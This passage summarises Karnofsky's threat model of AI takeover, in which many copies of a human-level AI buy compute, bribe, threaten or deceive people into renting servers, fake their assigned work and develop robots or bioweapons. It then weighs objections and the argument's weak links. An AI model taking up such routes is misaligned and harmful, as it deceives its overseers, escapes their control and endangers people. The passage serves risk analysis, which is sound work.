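Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computers to run many copies. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and assuming the system arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and 5 to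 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money, buy more computers and run more copies, perhaps reaching billions. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and asks only whether they could succeed.

People could try to switch off the AIs' computers, so the AIs would need computers that people could not easily reach. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could bribe, threaten or deceive people into renting property and servers for them. The AIs could instead stay in a company's own data centre and fake the results of their assigned work. Once secure, they could build robots, take over other computers or develop biological weapons.

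People already know how to do nearly everything on this list. Spies recruit agents, criminals hide behind front companies, and governments have made biological weapons. The AIs' victims might not predict a particular plan, but it would be a kind of plan that people can already imagine. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the Internet, so his argument does not depend on the chimpanzee analogy.

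Karnofsky answers two objections that apply to almost any such story. The first is that many companies and governments would have AIs, so none could dominate. He replies that this balance would not protect people if the AIs cooperated against them. The second is that people would see warning signs. He expects some, but points out that populations can quickly move from peace to revolt once they see a chance of winning, so a few isolated incidents might not lead people to stop using AI.

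His argument is also a chain of claims, several of which are open to doubt. The AIs might not share a goal, they might be unable to coordinate in secret, and they would depend at first on chips and electricity that people control. But people can study each of these claims now. They can estimate how many copies a data centre could run, test whether AIs will cooperate in secret, and decide how much military equipment to put under AI control.

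Having so many copies could also be a weakness. If they all came from one model, they might share its blind spots, just as copies of KataGo all fell for the same ring trick. Someone who found such a flaw could use it against hundreds of millions of AIs, at least until the AIs noticed and repaired it.
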